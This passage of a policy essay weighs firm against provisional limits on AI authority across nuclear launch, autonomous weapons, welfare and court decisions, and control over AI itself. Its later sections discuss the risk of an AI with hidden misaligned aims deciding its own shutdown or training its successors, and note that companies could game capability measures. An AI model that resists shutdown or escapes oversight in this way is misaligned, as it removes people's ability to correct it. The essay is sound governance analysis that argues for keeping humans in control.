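The ministry could therefore tie its trigger to the office instead of the model, using the number of caseworkers who can still judge a file unaided or the share of recommendations that staff overrule. If fewer than five caseworkers could judge a file unaided, for example, the office would have to train more before giving the software any further work. Managers might be tempted to count people who haven't judged a file in years. The ministry can test for that by having everyone on the list judge a share of the 120 stopped benefits it already rechecks, then comparing their answers.

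## Which decisions call for a firm limit now, and which for a provisional one?

Some limits on AI authority have to be firm before much evidence exists, while others can start as guesses that lawmakers expect to revise. The welfare ministry can recheck 120 stopped benefits, find its mistakes and change its rule next year, but no government can find out that way whether AI should decide to launch nuclear missiles.

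A firm limit is one that lawmakers adopt early and make hard to change. A provisional limit also applies from the start, but lawmakers build in a way to revise it, such as an expiry clause or a review clause.

### Five tests

Lawmakers can ask five questions about a decision before they choose between the two.

A limit should be provisional if it rests on how well AI performs now, because that reason may be out of date within a year or two. Reasons based on standing, such as the need for someone to answer for a wrong decision, can last even as models improve.

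The choice between a firm limit and a provisional one depends partly on whether people can undo a single wrong decision. A benefits office can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, though the claimant may have lost her home by then. When a mistake is final, as with a missile strike, even a pilot scheme can do the damage it was meant to detect.

Whether a limit should be firm from the start depends on how easily people can undo the delegation. The Dutch gave up their voting machines within two years, but an office without experienced caseworkers would need much longer to return to human decisions. Where withdrawal would be that slow, lawmakers have to set the limit before the delegation, however little they know at that point.

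While a limit keeps AI from making a decision, people lose little if nobody needs AI to make it, but they can lose a lot if AI would decide faster or more accurately.

Requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal a limit adds nothing if offices can ignore the limit without anyone noticing. Lawmakers may do better to require something that inspectors can check, such as a minimum number of staff who can judge a file unaided.

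| Test | Force and nuclear launch | Courts and public benefits | Authority over AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reason depend on AI's performance? | Launch: hardly. Other weapons: partly | Mostly for paperwork, much less for prison sentences | Hardly, because people can't rely on an AI to certify itself |
| Can people undo one wrong decision? | No | Often, if someone notices in time | Perhaps not |
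| Can people undo the delegation? | Only with difficulty once rivals have delegated too | Yes, while trained staff remain | Perhaps not |
| What do people lose by waiting? | Launch: very little. Other weapons: possibly a war | Speed, and sometimes accuracy | Shutdown: very little. Training successors: faster research |
| Can anyone see a breach? | Rarely | Yes, if inspectors watch the staff at work | Only with access to the company |
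| Which limit fits? | Launch: firm. Other weapons: firm for attacks on people, provisional for the rest | Mostly provisional, but firm for prison | Firm on who decides, provisional on the details |

The tests can conflict, and there is no formula for weighing them. A mistake with an autonomous weapon cannot be undone, which favours a firm limit, but a country that adopts one alone may be at a disadvantage in battle.

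### Nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence statement created no legal duty and set up no inspections.

The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued the other way in 2019. They wrote that newer missiles might leave an American president too little time to respond, and proposed an automated system, using AI, that could order retaliation. An enemy who knew about such a system would have less reason to hope that a surprise attack could prevent retaliation.

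But the system might also retaliate against an attack that hadn't happened. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had in fact triggered the warning. One good guess doesn't prove that officers are generally better at this than machines, and a more nervous man might have reported an attack.

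Nobody can test whether humans or AI would make better nuclear launch decisions, because there is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to measure error rates. Even people who care only about performance therefore lack the evidence to justify delegating these decisions to AI. Countries with missile submarines at sea also lose little by waiting, because the submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later on a human order.

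A breach is much harder to see, because no country lets foreign inspectors examine its launch system. The Lima sentence also covers only the decision itself. If a program tells a president that missiles will land in six minutes, and she has no time to check, she may be in the same position as the caseworker who clicks "approve". In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised more broadly to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise better addresses the real danger, but outsiders can't check it either.

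AI in nuclear command is still the easiest case for a firm limit. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on the global governance of AI, reports that a ban appears to be gaining support. Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because they have too many harmless uses, and thinks bans on particular uses have worked better in the past.

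### Did talks on autonomous weapons let practice settle first?

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, but they did not agree to start drafting a possible accord until 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will "elaborate" it by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

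Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. In the early hours of Saturday, delegates were still considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but an Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes much the same outcome.

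Navies had settled on some uses of autonomous weapons long before the treaty talks began. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's order. A ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would have taken away a defence that navies already relied on, so most treaty proposals treat such guns differently from weapons that target people.

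Since 2013, developers in Ukraine have also responded to jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, with software that steers the drone over the last stretch without the pilot. According to Chesterman, many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. That makes it awkward for them to condemn others for using the same weapons.

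But practice hasn't settled completely. ABC News cites activists who say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not yet widely adopted such drones. An early limit is therefore still possible for weapons that roam an area looking for people to attack, though it is too late for one on automatic guns on ships.

The length of the talks explains only part of the delay. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to permanently blind people before any army had come to rely on them. The weapon was easy to define, and few generals thought they needed it. Autonomy is much harder to define, and the countries that lead in developing it want to keep it. Faster talks under the same consensus rule would probably have met the same vetoes.

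Governments that want a treaty could leave the convention's process and write one among themselves, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but five of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, decided in 2025 to leave because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can find a stock of mines, but they can't tell by looking at a remotely piloted drone whether a software update has made it autonomous.

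A firm ban on autonomous attacks on people still seems right, because a mistaken killing can't be undone and part of the objection to such attacks is that no machine should decide to kill someone. The ban's supporters should admit that it would bind rivals only loosely. A provisional limit makes more sense for defences against missiles and drones, where a human may be too slow to save a ship.

### Facts and judgement in the welfare office

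In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) proposes dividing decisions between people and machines according to whether each decision depends on facts or judgement. A patient should want the best tool to decide whether a tumour is cancerous, even if that tool is a machine. But no fact settles what a country's immigration policy should be, or whether one neighbour's music matters more than another's quiet. On factual tasks, Schneier expects people and machines together to outperform either alone for a while, as they once did in chess, until machines do better alone.

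This explains why a court might let AI check whether a debt company filed the right papers but leave sentencing to a judge. But most decisions in courts and welfare offices require both checking facts and making a judgment. The software may establish that a claimant missed an appointment because her child was ill, and someone still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason.

Bail shows how the two fit together. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. In the best-known study, Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors used New York City records to simulate what would have happened if judges had followed an algorithm's predictions. The city could have had up to 25 per cent fewer missed court dates while jailing the same number of defendants, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people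 with no increase in missed court dates. The prediction is a matter of fact, but before the algorithm can release anyone, somebody has to make a value judgement between fewer missed dates and fewer people in jail.

One of Schneier's readers commented that human answers to moral questions often depend on whether it is before or after lunch. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings seemed to confirm this. Prisoners' success rate fell from about 65 per cent to almost nothing before each meal break, then recovered. Critics later found that the order of cases wasn't random, partly because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so hunger probably explains much less of the drop than it first appeared. But nobody disputes that judges are inconsistent. Caputo adds that people can often fix a fault once they have found it in an algorithm, but may not be able to fix a judge's prejudice.

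Human error is a good reason to let AI help, and sometimes to let it decide, but it doesn't help anyone choose the values. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that even if self-driving cars killed fewer people overall, a society might reasonably find those deaths less acceptable than deaths caused by human drivers. A count of errors can inform that choice, but someone has to decide which errors are worse.

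Schneier suggests that people might set the rules and have machines apply them, with hard cases passed back to people. In the welfare office, the software would then decide which cases are hard. If it classed the mother with the sick child as an easy case, no caseworker would see her. Claimants should therefore be able to ask for a caseworker, and the office should also send caseworkers a random sample of the "easy" cases.

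It can also be hard to tell from outside who made a decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human influences a decision from whether a human appears to. It uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases in which people seem to be involved but a machine has full control. In the imaginary office, a letter signed by a caseworker who never opened the file comes very close to this. The claimant doesn't know what she is arguing against, and voters can't properly debate whether machines should make such decisions if they think people still make them.

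Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also note that people sometimes prefer a process without human judgement. A lottery for scarce places is fair partly because no official can favour a friend. A limit that required a human to choose the winners would make the lottery worse.

Most limits on AI in benefits and small claims should therefore be provisional. The case for them rests heavily on how well AI performs, a good appeal can correct many mistakes, and waiting harms claimants. Limits should be firmest where a mistake costs someone their liberty. Quashing a sentence can't give back two years already spent in prison, many people would object to a machine imposing sentences even if it made few mistakes, and courts don't yet depend on AI for sentencing. Within benefits, the strongest candidate for a longer-lasting rule is the right to reach a person, which resembles the safeguard in Article 22 of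 the GDPR.

### Who can switch an AI off?

If the welfare office sets a bad limit, officials can correct it, but not easily if AI controls the correction. The powers that matter most here are shutting down an AI system, training its replacement, and changing the limits on both.

A long record of good performance is a poor reason for a government to let an AI take these decisions, although it may be a good reason to delegate the work that leads up to them. If the AI had a hidden fault in its aims, the same fault could affect its judgement about whether to shut down or what its successor should value. Letting it decide would remove the last check, and people would then be relying on the AI to find the fault in itself.

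Caputo looks for guidance in American administrative law, the rules under which Congress gives powers to expert agencies. Congress often knows less than the agency, and the agency may come to serve its own interests or those of the industry it regulates. Courts deal with these problems partly by checking the agency's procedure. They can ask whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, even if they can't judge the science.

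Caputo suggests that companies might let AI research a safety threshold under clear instructions, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. AI might also decide how to allocate the staff who test a system for dangers. But people might decide some matters themselves or oversee them closely, including the most important risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

Since 1928, American courts have required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The requirement is very loose, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down laws for handing over too much legislative power. A rule that people must give AI "meaningful guidance" could turn out just as weak. The comparison with agencies is also imperfect, because Congress can replace an agency's experts with others who disagree with them, whereas a company that gets all its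 advice from copies of one model may have no independent expert to ask.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out the values and priorities it wants Claude to have, Anthropic says it expects to let AI act alone in more situations as people gain reasons to trust it. But it sees giving AI high-stakes power that could become effectively irrevocable as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking that step now wherever possible. Most of Anthropic's limits are therefore provisional, but the one on irrevocable power is closer to firm.

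Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task that it can't finish within the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revision to guide its models from 2027. Either company can rewrite its document without asking anyone outside the company, so neither document protects the public as a law would.

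Keeping humans in control also raises the question of which humans. A model that always accepts shutdown gives power to whoever can shut it down, who may be a company executive or a dictator. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but should not resist being corrected or shut down. This only partly solves the problem, because the same people can still shut the model down. A law could require several people from different institutions to agree before anyone changes the most important limits.

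Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to settle the principle first. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The word "always" makes the principle permanent, but governments haven't yet agreed on it or on how to check compliance.

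The use of AI to train its successors is no longer at an early stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems. Anthropic proposes publishing how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have.

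Even with such access, evaluators may not be able to show the public what they saw. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles, which include giving evaluators access like an employee's and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI by itself. Companies have already delegated much of the work to AI. A speed limit would leave that delegation in place and is meant to keep the rest slow enough for people to follow.

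### Fixed limits and moving ones

On the day of Burnham's call, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes adjustable limits on AI. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even AI that shares people's aims could escape human control if it became far too clever for people to understand. They therefore argue that AI companies should agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable.

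Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to no limits at all. That criticism is too harsh if someone outside the companies judges the safeguards, since that person could refuse to approve them for years. It is fairer if each company judges its own, because a company under pressure from a rival could always find its safeguards adequate.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words, and the model gave the word that actually came next in each place a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Then:

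Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = e^Loss

If a model gives every correct word (in practice, every correct piece of a word) a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might reach 3. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go on.

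Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by offering to work with OpenAI and publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that companies measure loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning. That later stage of training teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems, so loss leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. A company could stop the first stage just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved on the second.

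A good measure would solve only part of the problem, because a limit on capability doesn't determine which decisions AI may make. A fairly weak model could have authority to stop people's benefits, while a very strong one could be confined to giving advice. The decision to launch nuclear weapons should stay with people wherever the capability limit is set. Capability limits matter more for authority over AI itself, because they give people time to learn how to oversee a system before depending on it.

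The sensible arrangement is to let the thresholds change but fix the rule about who may change them. Nobody knows what perplexity threshold will be right in 2028, so a permanent figure would almost certainly be wrong. But lawmakers can decide with very little forecasting that accountable people should approve each change, not the AI or the company that sells it. Those people also have to review each change carefully, because if an overworked committee accepts every threshold that AI drafts, AI is in effect setting the thresholds.

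### Could stronger institutions do more than limits?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They also see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want more effort put into reforming institutions and building society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

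This argument is strong in the case of the welfare office. In the earlier model of the ministry's choice, a limit was worth 28 and delegating was worth 18, partly because each period of bad AI decisions did harm of 20. If emergency payments and a quick appeal reduced this harm to 5, delegating would be worth 33 before subtracting their cost, and the ministry might not need the limit. The same reforms would also help people whom human officials had wrongly cut off, which no limit on AI can do.

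If organisations change slowly, governments can start with provisional limits in many places, as long as they revise them before offices come to depend on the software.

Resilience helps least where nothing would be left to repair, as after a nuclear exchange. It also depends on people being able to change course when something goes wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. If this automation puts the training and shutdown of AI systems beyond human control, better courts and welfare offices won't be enough to regain it.
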